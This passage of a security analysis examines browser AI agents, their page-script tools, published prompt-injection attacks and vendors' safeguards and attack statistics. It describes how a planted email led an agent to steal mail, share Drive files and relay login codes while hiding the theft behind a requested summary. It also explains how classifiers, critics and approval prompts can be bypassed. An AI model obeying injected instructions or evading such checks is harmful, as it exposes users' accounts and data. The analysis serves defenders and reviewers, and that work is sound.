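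### Where a particular agent sits

The software around a model may have more power than the model can use. Through its debugger permission, Claude in Chrome's extension can send protocol commands to tabs, frames and background scripts. According to Google's documentation, extensions cannot use every part of the protocol, though an older version of its list of available parts includes those for network traffic, running scripts and storage. Extensions are also limited in where they can attach. Zorčec (2021) asked in *Debugger, target, autoAttach questions* how to attach to new tabs before they load, and was told that an extension could not do this for all tabs and that an external program would be a better choice.

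The model in Claude in Chrome has less access than the extension. None of the 21 tools that sshh12 lists returns the browser's cookies or lets the model send protocol commands of its choice. That puts the agent at the page-script level, although its extension has some of the powers of the level above. Google's package has a full protocol connection, but the model can request only what the tools offer. The package's network reader returns cookie headers, as described earlier, so the model can still get some HttpOnly cookies.

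One way to connect software to Chrome is to open a debugging port, and the protocol has no password of its own. Google warns that any application on the machine can connect to the port and control the browser. A coding agent that can run programs on the user's computer could therefore write one that controls the browser, even if the operator has removed its browser tools. A reviewer should check for an open port as well as read the tool list.

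### Why the number of tools says little

The number of tools in Google's package is a poor measure of what an agent can do with it. The documentation lists 45 tools, some of them off by default. The `--slim` setting reduces these to three, for navigation, screenshots and running scripts, but the script tool can replace many of the others. A script can read the page's text, fill in a form and press a button. It can also read many of the addresses from which the page has loaded data, because the browser records them for scripts that measure performance. Google recommends the slim set for "basic browser tasks", and its sample configuration combines it with headless mode, which gives the user no browser window to watch.

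The slim set does remove some access. A page script can't take the memory snapshots described earlier or read HttpOnly cookies from request headers, as the full network reader can. But many of the other missing tools, such as those for resizing the window or simulating a slow connection, were of little use to an attacker. Removing the script tool would reduce the agent's access a great deal.

According to sshh12, version 1.0.56 of Claude in Chrome had a quick mode in which the extension sent the model an empty list of tools. The model instead wrote short commands, each beginning with one or two letters, and the extension carried them out. The most powerful of these commands ran JavaScript, and anyone who checked only the tool list would have missed it.

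A reviewer can better judge a tool's privilege by considering the full range of inputs it accepts. A tool for resizing a window accepts two numbers, and the worst input leaves the window an awkward size. A script tool accepts a program, so it can do anything a program can do in that page. Narrow tools are also easier to control. An operator can allow a tool that reads invoice totals while withholding one that changes bank details, but a general script tool can do both.

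Permissions can have the same gap. In version 1.0.56, sshh12 found permission types for actions such as clicking, typing and reading a page, but none specifically for running a script. The extension also checked that the tab was still on the expected domain before it clicked or typed, but sshh12's list of actions covered by that check does not mention scripts. Anthropic may have handled scripts in another way or changed this since. To find out, a reviewer can run a harmless test like Roesner and Kohlbrenner's, asking the agent to change a page's background colour by script and noting whether it requests approval, and for what.

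### Why a script is harder to review than a click

When a person approves a click on a "Send" button and the message is on the screen, the likely result is clear. A script is harder to check because its behaviour may depend on data that isn't in the script. For example, it might go through every message in a list and treat each one differently according to its contents. To know what the script will do, the reviewer would need to know what is in those messages, which strangers may have written.

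A script's effect also depends on the page. Calling a function named `refresh` may reload a table or submit an order, depending on how the site's developers wrote it. A hostile page's code may have altered functions that the agent's script relies on. The harm is limited because the attacker already controls that page, but the script may return false information or new instructions to the model.

Software can't reliably distinguish scripts that only read from those that change something. Chrome's developer tools can try to evaluate JavaScript without side effects, so that inspecting a value doesn't accidentally alter the page. Chromium describes this feature as a best-effort aid for developers and explicitly not a security boundary. Even if the sorting were perfect, a script that only reads could still return an access token to the model.

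A script's purpose is the hardest thing to judge, because the code doesn't show why the agent wrote it or what will happen to the result. A developer investigating a failed login may need a script that reads the stored token and sends a test request, and a script that steals the token could begin with the same lines.

Approval prompts also depend on the user reading them. Zenity warns that frequent requests cause approval fatigue, which tempts people to switch to the mode that doesn't ask. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite older research showing that users do not reliably notice or act on security warnings. Both problems are likely to be worse for scripts, since many people who use a browser agent for email can't read JavaScript. Showing them the full code offers little more protection than a generic request to continue.

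### What developers need it for

Console errors and network requests were enough to explain the broken sign-up form described earlier. Developers need the script tool for faults that don't show up in either.

Google's *Chrome DevTools (MCP) for your AI agent* includes a sample task in which a page on the developer's own machine "looks strange and off". If the page scrolls sideways when it shouldn't, a script can measure every element and find any that is wider than the window. If a button stays greyed out, a script can check the variable that should have enabled it. An agent limited to clicking and screenshots would have to guess the cause, change the code and look again.

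A page-script tool also helps with testing. To find out how a shopping basket behaves with 500 items, an agent can use a script to create them instead of clicking "Add" 500 times. It can then check whether the total on the page exactly matches the correct figure. Each tool call takes time and costs money, so doing the work in one call saves both. An attacker can also use the tool to do a lot in one call, before the user can react.

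Some debugging jobs don't need general scripts. Google's package has separate tools for auditing a page's accessibility, simulating a phone and looking for memory leaks. An operator whose developers mainly need these tools can provide them without the script tool, although the memory tools put tokens at risk, as described earlier.

Most of the work that does need scripts can be done on a half-built site with a dummy account, where a hijacked agent would find little worth taking. Faults that appear only with real data are harder to handle safely. Google's *Streamline your AI coding workflow with Chrome DevTools for agents 1.0* (2026) promotes auto-connect for this purpose, using the example of an agent that investigates a dashboard behind a login without the user having to log in again. But the connection covers the whole browser profile, so the agent may also be able to reach the user's mail.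 A developer who can't reproduce the fault with test data can at least log in to only the dashboard in a separate profile, and disconnect the agent once it has found the cause.

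## What hijacked browser sessions reached in published tests

On 5 August 2026, Zenity followed its threat analysis of Claude in Chrome by publishing a demonstration of what an attacker could reach through the extension. The attack required one hostile email and a user who asked for a summary. Zenity's researchers copied the victim's inbox, gave themselves access to every file in the victim's Google Drive, and took over accounts at Slack, X and Claude.ai.

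### One email and a request for a summary

The email looked like a friendly invitation to coffee, but it also contained instructions for the agent, Claude. The user didn't have to open it. When the user asked Claude to summarise recent emails, Claude read this one with the others and followed the instructions. The researchers first made Claude display a harmless alert box, then moved on to the user's data.

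A script collected the recent messages, including their full text, and sent them to Zenity's server. Claude then wrote the summary the user had asked for, so the user saw no sign of the theft. In the Drive test, the agent opened the site and ran a script that added the attacker's account as an editor of every file.

All three account takeovers relied on reading the victim's email. Slack and Claude.ai let people log in with a code or link sent by email, and X emails a code to anyone resetting a password. Zenity's software started each login or reset. For Slack, it used a second copy of Claude in Chrome on the attacker's side. The script in the victim's browser waited for the email, read the code or link, and used it or passed it on. The attacker could then read the victim's Slack history and post as the victim. The Claude.ai account contained past chats, uploaded files, and connections to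 any other services the user had linked.

Zenity reports that the attack worked in both of the extension's permission modes, including the default, which asks before acting. In that mode, sharing the Drive files required the user to approve a plan that covered Drive as well as email. Zenity's "zero-click" label for this research therefore describes the mail theft more accurately than the file sharing.

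The write-up gives no success rate. Claude refused scripts that looked openly harmful, and the researchers had to work around those refusals. The test is good evidence of what a successful hijack can reach, but little evidence of how often an attacker would succeed.

### Which tools the attack used

The extension's page-reading tools brought the email into Claude's context, and its navigation tool opened Drive. The page-script tool did nearly everything else. In Gmail, the script requested messages from Google's server, and the browser attached the user's cookies, as it does for any script in the page. The script could send the stolen mail directly to the attacker without passing it through Claude's conversation. In Drive, the script found the files and sent the sharing requests in batches without opening a sharing window.

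Zenity doesn't report any use of the network request reader or the console reader in the attack. Those tools might have exposed credentials, but the attacker didn't need to copy a Google credential because a script could act inside pages where the user was already logged in.

### The reports to Anthropic

Zenity sent Anthropic two reports through HackerOne, a service that handles vulnerability reports for companies. The first, dated 27 December 2025, showed that an email could make the agent run a script on any site. It was closed on 27 January 2026 as "informative", HackerOne's label for a report that is useful but doesn't call for a fix. The second, dated 12 January 2026, covered the account takeovers. HackerOne closed it the next day as a duplicate of the first, and on 27 January Anthropic said the report was ineligible for its vulnerability disclosure programme. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click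 AI Browser Hacking* simplifies this by describing both reports as "informative".

Zenity wrote in August that the vulnerabilities remained. On 26 August, Anthropic made the extension generally available with a classifier that checks each action, and published the low attack success rates mentioned earlier. Zenity's result may therefore not apply to the current version.

### The same attack without page script

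This comparison is an inference, because Zenity did not report a test without the script tool. It assumes that the attacker has hijacked an agent that can open pages, read, click and type in the same logged-in browser.

| Zenity's result | Without page script | What would probably change |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the inbox | Remains | Much slower, with messages opening on the screen and perhaps copies in the Sent folder |
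| Sharing every Drive file | Remains | Slower, with sharing windows visible |
| Taking over Slack and X | Remains | Slightly slower, because the agent only has to find and pass on a short code |
| Taking over Claude.ai | Remains | Slightly slower, because the agent has to find and pass on a login link |
| Doing all this unseen during a summary | Mostly vanishes | The agent would have to leave the summary and work through visible pages |

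The account takeovers would change least. The attacker can do most of the work on another machine and needs the victim's browser only to get one email. An agent that can read an inbox can read a login code and pass it on by typing it into a form. It might have to check the inbox more than once before the code expired, but it wouldn't have to run a program.

An agent might be able to share many Drive files with a few clicks, since it could select several at once or share a folder, which normally gives access to everything in it. Copying a large inbox would take far longer because the agent would have to read the messages and then send their contents somewhere. An attacker with little time could instead have the agent search for a few valuable emails.

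The attacker would also have less control over an agent that can only click. Zenity had to persuade Claude to run a script, which then ran without further decisions from the model. An agent limited to clicking needs a new decision for each step, so the model has more chances to refuse. Clicking is also slower, but that helps only if someone is watching. A user who starts a summary and goes to a meeting may return to an inbox that shows no sign of the attack.

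Two other sets of tests suggest that most of the results would remain. LayerX, a browser security company, made Claude in Chrome share a Drive file with an outsider by clicking a button on the page. It also made Claude email a summary of the user's last five messages to an outsider and then delete the sent copy. LayerX used a malicious extension, which an attacker relying on an email would not have.

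OpenAI says the agent mode in its Atlas browser cannot run code in the browser, according to Futurism. Even so, in Zenity's tests, a comment planted on X led Atlas to open WhatsApp, read the user's contact list and send a phishing message to every contact.

Removing page script would therefore make the attack much slower and easier to notice, but it would probably not prevent any of the five results. Keeping the mailbox out of the agent's browser would protect better against this attack, because all the account takeovers depended on email.

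### Why the effects last

Ending the hijacked session doesn't undo the Drive sharing. Google stores each file's permissions separately from the owner's login, and the attacker opens the files from their own account. The attacker keeps access until someone removes them from the files, even if the owner logs out everywhere, changes the password and resets two-factor authentication. In Zenity's test, the attacker had editor access, so they could also have altered the files.

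An attacker's access to a taken-over account lasts for a similar reason. When the attacker completes the login, Slack or X issues a new session identifier to the attacker's machine. Closing the victim's browser or changing the Google password does not end that session. If the attacker has also reset the account's password, the victim may be unable to log in to end it.

If the user had connected Gmail or Drive to Claude, the attacker could use the stolen Claude.ai account to reach those services after the original hijack ended. A user who secured only the Google password and the browser might miss this access.

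Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* reports that Atlas added an attacker to a private GitHub repository, which gave the attacker continuing access to the source code. It also describes false entries planted in a browser's history, which agents later read and treated as facts about the user. The entries stay until the user clears the history, so they can mislead an agent during tasks unrelated to the original attack.

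### Other routes to the same tools

Researchers have also reached Claude in Chrome's tools without hiding instructions in text that the agent reads.

- **ShadowPrompt.** Any website could send Claude a prompt as if the user had typed it, and Koi, a company that secures browser extensions, used this to obtain a lasting access token for a Google account. Anthropic fixed the extension on 15 January 2026, and the supplier of a CAPTCHA component involved in the attack fixed its part on 19 February.
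- **ClaudeBleed.** Another extension in the same browser could give Claude instructions, which is how LayerX carried out the sharing and email tests described above. Anthropic issued a partial fix in version 1.0.70 on 6 May 2026, and other extensions were later limited to nine fixed tasks.
- **Origin's local-access finding.** A program already running on the user's computer could call the extension's tools directly, including page script and control of the mouse and keyboard, as Hand (2026), in *How we hijacked a browser through Claude's Chrome extension*, reported for the security company Origin. Anthropic closed the report without announcing a fix, because the attack requires code on the machine.

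The nine tasks in the ClaudeBleed fix include reading the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked version 1.0.80 and confirmed that another extension could still start these tasks. No patch was available on 14 July. In the default mode, the user would have to approve the task before Claude read anything. By September, *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks* (Borah, 2026) described the flaw as closed but mentioned no fix after version 1.0.70. An operator would therefore need to check the current status with Anthropic.

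Anthropic's objection to Hand's report is partly valid, because a malicious program running under the user's account can often steal browser data or record keystrokes without an agent's help. But the extension still gives the program a convenient way to work in logged-in pages. The program's requests also go straight to the tools, so the model can't stop them by refusing.

The objection is weaker for ClaudeBleed. LayerX's extension declared no special permissions, yet it could use an agent that could work in Gmail, Drive and GitHub. The extension did have to run a script on claude.ai, and The Hacker News advises users to review any extension that can read or change data there. The objection doesn't apply to ShadowPrompt, which required only a visit to a web page, or to Zenity's attack, which required only an email.

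Koi reported ShadowPrompt to Anthropic on 26 December 2025, one day before Zenity's first report. Anthropic confirmed ShadowPrompt within a day and fixed the extension within three weeks, but Zenity's report ended without a fix. ShadowPrompt depended on a coding mistake that Anthropic could correct, whereas Zenity's attack used the agent's normal ability to read untrusted text and run scripts in logged-in pages. Borah draws the same distinction between bugs, which a vendor can patch, and the authority an agent has while it works.

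### PleaseFix and other browser agents

The Claude in Chrome test was part of a larger project called PleaseFix. Zenity first disclosed it in March 2026 with attacks on Perplexity's Comet, and presented results for five browser agents at the Black Hat security conference in August. The other four agents reached the following:

| Agent | What the tests reached | What would remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
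| Comet | Files on the computer, the user's 1Password vault, and control of the machine through locally installed AI software | The attacker has the stored passwords, and the user is locked out of the vault |
| Atlas | WhatsApp contacts, an Amazon order sent to the attacker's address, and a private GitHub repository | The attacker can still read the source code |
| Gemini in Chrome | An Amazon cloud account, and code execution through a programming notebook on the user's computer | Live servers are gone |
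| Copilot in Edge | The full browsing history and a database managed from the user's computer | The attacker has the history, and the database is corrupted |

These results suggest that an agent can cause serious harm without a page-script tool. In the university tests described earlier, Claude in Chrome was the only one of these products that would run new JavaScript in a page. The others had different kinds of access. In *Pwning Agentic Browsers with PleaseFix*, Zenity's Cohen and Bargury (2026) point to Comet's access to the file system and to Gemini's and Edge's ability to reach programs on the user's machine. Comet got into the password vault because the user had left the 1Password extension unlocked.

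Someone comparing products should therefore ask about access to local files, local services and other extensions as well as developer tools. For example, a database console on a developer's computer may have no password because it only accepts connections from that computer, so an agent running there can open it too.

On 22 October 2025, Zenity told Perplexity about the Comet attacks, and Perplexity blocked the agent from opening local file paths. Zenity got past that block twice and reported both methods. By 13 February 2026 it had confirmed that the attacks no longer worked, according to Hackread's *PleaseFix Flaw Lets Hackers Access 1Password Vault via Comet AI Browser*. OpenAI acknowledged the Atlas findings in January and closed Atlas on 9 August, four days after Zenity published the findings. Some vendors declined to make changes and called the behaviour intended, according to Notebookcheck's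 *Claude, Gemini, Comet*.

PleaseFix is the work of one company, Zenity, which announced $125 million in new funding during the same conference. Academic tests give some independent support. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, showed that a page could use Atlas's agent mode to take data from another site embedded in it. OpenAI declined their report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. The researchers also found the conditions for similar theft in Claude in Chrome, Comet and Chrome with Gemini. They warned users particularly about Claude in Chrome because it can run JavaScript in pages. Browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer, according to the university.

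Lee, Keum and colleagues tested two open-source agentic browsers and seven extensions in *Site Isolation is Dead* and found all nine vulnerable. In one demonstration, the attacker retrieved a user's unpublished paper from a conference website and sent phishing emails in the user's name. The attacker first had to exploit a flaw in the browser itself and take control of the process displaying a web page, which is much harder than sending an email. But the researchers count, on average, at least one such flaw in Chrome every two months between 2023 and 2025.

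In September 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security disclosed BragJack, which let one malicious extension take over the AI agents in five browser products, including Claude in Chrome. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, reports that the attacks reached local files, screenshots and the user's email. Google and Microsoft issued patches. As with ClaudeBleed, the user must already have installed the malicious extension.

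### Real-world cases

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a criminal hijacking a browser agent in a real user's logged-in session. Every result above comes from researchers' demonstrations. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), says the flaws Zenity found caused significant harm to users, but its summary is AI-generated, treats the demonstration as the incident and names no victim.

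Criminals have used a related method against other AI agents. Zenity found a campaign that distributed copies of legitimate "skills", packages of instructions that users add to an agent. The attackers waited until the copies had a good reputation, then changed them to make agents search developers' computers for keys and passwords. The affected group of skills had well over a million installations before Vercel and GitHub removed the listings, though that figure doesn't measure how many people lost credentials.

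The lack of confirmed browser cases is only modestly reassuring, because some attacks may have gone unnoticed or been blamed on a stolen password. A hijacked agent's requests look like the user's own, so a company checking its records for logins from strange places would find nothing unusual.

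## Telling soft guardrails from hard limits

Zenity's email attack worked even though the extension's system prompt warned Claude about injected instructions, Anthropic had trained the model to resist them, and the default mode had Claude ask the user before acting. Anthropic has since added more safeguards, and attacks now succeed far less often in its tests. Someone approving an agent still needs to know which safeguards would limit the damage if an attack succeeded.

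A safeguard is a hard limit if it would still hold when an attacker chose every word the model outputs, because ordinary code blocks the action or the agent lacks the access needed to take it. If the safeguard would fail in that case, or would hold only if some model's judgment was correct, it is a soft guardrail.

For this question, we assume an attacker who can request any tool the agent has, with any inputs, but can't change the code that receives the request. Real attackers rarely get that much control, since the model may refuse an injected instruction or follow only part of it. Assuming the worst means we don't have to estimate how well the model will resist.

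| Safeguard | Would it still hold? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| System-prompt rules | No | The rules are text for the model to follow, and the attacker's output ignores them |
| Safety training | No | Training makes harmful output less likely, but here the attacker already controls the output |
| Injection probes | No, if they only warn the model | A hijacked model can disregard the warning |
| Action classifiers | Sometimes | The classifier still checks each action but can misjudge it |
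| A separate critic model | Sometimes | The critic can also misjudge, and the attacker writes the request it checks |
| User approval | Sometimes | Code can hold the action until someone responds, but that person may approve it |
| Site blocklist enforced in code | Yes, for the listed sites | Code compares the address with the list and refuses |
| A tool that is absent | Yes, for that tool | No code exists to carry out the request |

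The hard limits in the last two rows are narrow. A blocklist has no effect on a site that isn't on it, and removing a tool achieves little if another tool can do the same job.

People sometimes put safeguards in the wrong group. Zenity accurately called the injection warnings in Claude in Chrome's system prompt "soft boundaries." *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) applies the phrase to Anthropic's site blocks as well. That would be right if the model had to remember which sites to avoid, but if the extension's code checks the address, the model can't cross the boundary.

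### Probes, classifiers and critics

Anthropic calls a detector trained to spot likely injections in tool results a probe. When a probe flags something, according to Anthropic, the software warns Claude to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user. This safeguard therefore depends on Claude, the model the attacker is trying to fool, to act on the warning.

Google's (2026) guidance for developers of browser agents is stricter. It recommends that if a classifier detects an injection in a tool's output, the software should return an error instead, so that the agent never sees the text. An attack the classifier misses can still influence the model.

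Anthropic's action classifier checks what Claude is about to do, such as opening a new site or typing into a page, against the user's original request and blocks actions that don't match. This can stop an agent that has already accepted an attacker's instructions. But the classifier only estimates whether an action fits the task, and some harmful actions do fit. If the user asked for replies to several emails, a message to one more address may look like part of the job.

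The classifier may also receive some of the attacker's text. According to Anthropic, it can use the latest screenshot. This helps it assess what a click would do, but a screenshot of a hostile page also contains whatever the attacker put there.

Google made the opposite choice for Gemini in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, which approves or rejects each proposed action. It receives information about the action but no unfiltered web content, so text on a page can't reach it directly. But an attacker who controls the agent's output still writes the proposed action and could make it look routine. The critic also has less context, so it may receive a proposal to send a message without any information showing that the recipient's address came from a hostile page.

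Using several of these checks together helps, but less so if they miss the same attacks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, its probes examine incoming data and its classifier examines outgoing actions, so an attack would have to defeat both independently. If each layer missed one attack in ten, one in a hundred would get past both if their mistakes were unrelated, but one in ten would if they missed the same attacks. An injection that closely resembles the user's own request might get past both, since neither the incoming text nor the resulting action would look very unusual.

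### Code that enforces a model's decision

Some safeguards combine a soft decision with hard enforcement. In Google's design for Gemini in Chrome, a gating function decides which origins are relevant to each task. The agent may read some of these origins, and may read, click and type on the others. Chrome can enforce part of this by withholding from the agent any content from origins the function did not select.

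The gating function relies on a model's judgement, so it may admit an origin that the task doesn't need. After that, a hijacked agent still needs the gating function's approval to add another origin, and the function decides without seeing the hostile page. Parker notes that Google's first version was simpler and tracked only the origins where the agent could both read and act.

Other parts of Chrome's design don't rely on a model's judgment. The agent has no direct access to stored passwords. Before the agent opens an address, Chrome checks it against a list of sensitive sites and asks the user to confirm if there's a match. Chrome also restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones, which makes it harder for an attacker to get the agent to leak data in a URL. The promise is weaker for messages and purchases, where the agent "will try to pause" and get permission.

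### What an approval prompt depends on

Claude in Chrome now has three approval modes, which Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes as follows:

| Mode | What happens before an action runs | What would remain if an attacker chose the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Manually approve | The user allows or denies the action, or approves a plan beforehand in the older side panel | The user's chance to refuse |
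| Automatically approve | A classifier checks the action, then allows it, blocks it or has Claude ask the user | The classifier's chance to block it |
| Skip all approvals | Nothing checks the action automatically | Whatever limits exist elsewhere |

The automatic mode is the default in the newer side panel, which runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks. If the classifier keeps blocking actions, the extension goes back to asking the user about each step. By default, a model now judges actions instead of a person. That isn't necessarily worse, since people tire of prompts and the classifier checks every action. But an operator who approved the extension because it asked users before acting should check which mode its users now have.

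Zenity found that an approved plan did not confine the agent, even when nobody was attacking it. The older side panel shows the user a plan that briefly describes the intended steps and lists domains. In Zenity's test of the beta, the user asked for a page summary and approved a simple plan. Claude also visited Wikipedia, which the plan didn't mention. Zenity thinks Claude was acting in good faith. The visit did no harm, but it suggests that the plan recorded the model's intentions and that no code enforced it.

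Anthropic now promises that Claude will use only the websites in the plan and will ask before departing from it. Code could enforce the website restriction by comparing each address with the approved list. The promise to ask is harder to enforce, because no simple comparison can show whether a particular click belongs to a step described as "extract the page content". In the newer side panel, there is no plan, and Claude asks about individual actions instead.

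Enforcing the plan would not help if the attacker had influenced its contents. A person in a hurry might approve a plan like the one in Zenity's Drive test without wondering why an email summary needed access to Drive.

An approval prompt works as a limit only if the software accepts answers from the user alone and shows the action that will actually run. In the ClaudeBleed attack, a malicious extension got actions approved without any person agreeing to them, according to Borah, who calls a gate that software can satisfy "a logging feature, not a control". The prompt also can't rely on the model's summary of the action, since a hijacked model could write a misleading one.

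Anthropic's list of prohibited actions is similarly unclear. It includes making purchases, creating accounts, permanently deleting messages and "completing instructions from emails or web content". Ordinary code can't enforce that last rule, because nobody has solved the problem of recognising injected instructions, so at least part of the list must depend on a model. The documentation is inconsistent about the rest. The guide prohibits purchases in every mode, but Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes Claude asking before it makes one. The guide also requires explicit permission for some actions in every mode, yet describes the third mode as one in which Claude doesn't pause to ask. Operators who rely on any of these rules should test them with a dummy account.

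### Chrome's "deterministic" guardrails

Google's guidance divides safeguards in nearly the same way. It covers agents that use WebMCP, a system through which websites offer tools to an agent in the browser. Google calls safeguards deterministic if they are precisely reproducible and probabilistic if they rely on a language model. It lists four deterministic ones:

- limiting how much text a tool can return
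- telling the model, in its system instructions, to recognise a label that marks a tool's content as untrusted
- restricting which origins the agent can interact with
- asking the user to confirm actions

The second fails the attacker-chooses-every-word test. The instruction is the same each time, but it only works if the model obeys it, and a hijacked model doesn't. Google's page later explains this item under the probabilistic heading, so its place in the first list may be an editing mistake. A developer could turn the label into a hard limit by writing code that reads it and enforces a rule, such as blocking outgoing messages for the rest of a session once untrusted content has entered the conversation.

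The other three show that a reproducible check can still be weak. A limit on text length holds whatever the model outputs, but a short injection fits within it. The confirmation rule is weak because it relies on labels that the website supplies. Google advises developers to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or labels clearly mark it as read-only, but it also names malicious tool definitions as one of the two main attacks on these agents. Code that skips confirmation for any tool labelled read-only would do so every time, even when a hostile site had mislabelled the tool. A reviewer therefore needs to ask who controls the information a check uses, as well as whether code performs the check.

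Google correctly classes "spotlighting" as a probabilistic safeguard. It marks untrusted text so the model can recognise it as data. One version encodes the text, which prevents an attacker from faking the end of the marked passage but makes the text about a third longer. The model still has to decode and read the attacker's words, so the protection depends on the model obeying system instructions not to follow them.

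### Anthropic's attack success rates

Anthropic has published more figures on attacks against its browser agent than most vendors, and they show large improvements. It has also changed the test several times:

| Published | Test | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 test cases covering 29 scenarios, with the agent acting autonomously | 23.6% | 11.2% |
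| November 2025 | An adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5: 8.0% | Opus 4.5: 1.4% |
| August 2026 | Stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find weaknesses | Opus 4.5: 17.6%; Opus 5: 3.8% | Fable 5: 0.3%; Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5: none |
| September 2026 | 110 scenarios with 10 attempts each | Fable 5: 6.04%; Fable 5.1: 2.64%; Opus 5: 2.09%; Sonnet 5: 0.28% | Fable 5: 0.09%; the other three: none |

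The first row is now out of date. Anthropic also reported that its early safeguards cut the success rate of four browser-specific types of attack from 35.7% to zero, though 11.2% of the wider set still succeeded in the same release. By August 2026, Anthropic's newer models resisted every attack in the older test it had developed for the pilot, even without probes or classifiers, so it retired the test.

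Opus 4.5's results show how much the choice of attacks matters. With the improved safeguards of November 2025, it failed 1.4% of the time against the attacker Anthropic used then. On the harder test of August 2026, with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025, it failed 16.7% of the time. Anthropic had also changed some settings and its grading, so the attacks may not explain the entire difference. But a safeguard that looked very effective against the earlier attacks made little difference against the later ones, where probes reduced the failure rate only from 17.6% to 16.7%.

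The August figures for newer models reflect the combined effect of better training, better probes and the action classifier. They count only attacks that reached the model, because an agent sometimes finishes a task without encountering the hostile text. Anthropic checked the successful attacks on Fable 5 by hand and rated them all as low severity.

For the September test, Anthropic selected scenarios in which the model always encounters the attack, and a program checked whether each injection had worked. Anthropic's cybersecurity and biology filters can pass a request from Fable 5.1 to an older model, and 21 of the 29 successful attacks involved such a substitution. The model an operator chooses is therefore not always the one that reads the hostile page. With the classifier and probes on, none of the attacks against Fable 5.1 succeeded.

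Anthropic released a newer system card, for Fable 5.2, in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists a section of it on prompt injection in agentic systems. Anyone approving an agent that uses Fable 5.2 should start with that card.

Some commentary is much more out of date. Borah's article, which the Cloud Security Alliance published on 4 September 2026, still gives 11.2% as the proportion of attacks that succeed, although Anthropic had already published the far lower August figures. Borah, whose employer Akto sells security for AI agents, also applies the 11% to "thousands of daily sessions", but the percentage describes attacks, and most sessions presumably contain none. Borah's advice to remove whatever the agent doesn't need is independent of the old figure.

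### Whether the tests covered page script

Anthropic doesn't mention the page-script tool in its accounts of the August and September tests. In the September test, the attacks reached the model through screenshots or pages it read, but that doesn't show what the model could do after reading them.

The omission matters because the classifier may be less reliable for scripts. Anthropic's examples of actions the classifier checks include opening a site, typing text, submitting a form, sending a message and downloading a file. These are all easier to compare with a user's request than a script is, for the reasons given earlier. Anthropic states in its permissions guide that the automatic mode reviews every action, which should include scripts. But a high success rate at catching bad clicks wouldn't show how well the classifier judges JavaScript.

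The severity ratings raise the same issue. A successful injection may do little harm in a scenario where the attacker can only submit one form, but a lot of harm if the attacker can run code in the user's mail. An operator who plans to leave the script tool on could ask Anthropic whether the tool was available during testing, how many attacks tried to use it, and whether the classifier sees the full script. Repeating Zenity's attack would also be useful.

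### From a small rate to many attacks

If each attack independently has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a success rate of 0.3% and 200 attacks, this is 1 − 0.997²⁰⁰, or about 45%.

| Success rate per attack | 10 attacks | 200 attacks | 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | 70% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 1.4% | 13% | 94% | Almost certain |
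| 0.3% | 3% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.09% (1 in 1,100) | 0.9% | 17% | 60% |

Operators know least about the number of attacks. One person using an agent on a few internal sites may never encounter any. A company whose staff use agents to read mail from the public could receive 200 without noticing.

Outcomes are rarely independent in practice, as the September results show. Fable 5.1 without safeguards failed in 29 of 1,100 attempts. If those failures had been spread at random, about 26 of the 110 scenarios would have had at least one, but only ten did. Attacks succeeded 29% of the time in those ten scenarios and never in the other hundred, so the average of 2.64% doesn't describe either group well.

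VentureBeat reported a similar pattern for the older Opus 4.6 in a test where the model operated a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. The formula would predict at least one success within ten attempts in 86% of cases, but the actual figure was 78.6% even after 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced that to 57.1%. Apparently, every attack failed in some scenarios, while in others one succeeded quickly.

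Clustering makes a random attack less likely to find a weakness, but an attacker who does find one can use it repeatedly. Anthropic points out that someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. Those attacks would tend to succeed or fail together. Most campaigns could cause a company no losses, while one could compromise many accounts.

### What a score of zero leaves open

A test with no successful attacks doesn't establish a success rate of zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly look for the largest *p* that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

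The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in an earlier set of 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, the true success rate for attacks could still be as high as 3/129, or 2.3%.

With all safeguards on, Fable 5.1 had no successful attacks in 1,100 attempts. If the attempts were all independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.27%. If the ten attempts within each scenario were so alike that they amounted to one trial, the limit would be 3/110, or 2.7%. The right figure probably lies between the two. Even at 0.27%, 200 attacks would have about a 42% chance of at least one success, close to the chance at Fable 5's rate of 0.3%. The difference between "none" and "0.3%" therefore doesn't give a buyer good reason to consider one product safe and the other unsafe.

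The true rate may also be far below these limits. The calculation shows what the test can't rule out.

### Attackers who adapt

This arithmetic assumes that future attacks resemble the ones in the test. But an attacker who fails can change the attack and try again, so the chance of success may rise with each attempt.

Anthropic's coding tests show how large the effect can be. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, built an automated attacker that improves through practice and gave it 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with thinking and probes on, it succeeded in 0.39% of attempts and at least once in 11 of the scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer on more varied attacks. Against the same model with probes on, this version succeeded in 18.21% of attempts and at least once in all 40 scenarios.

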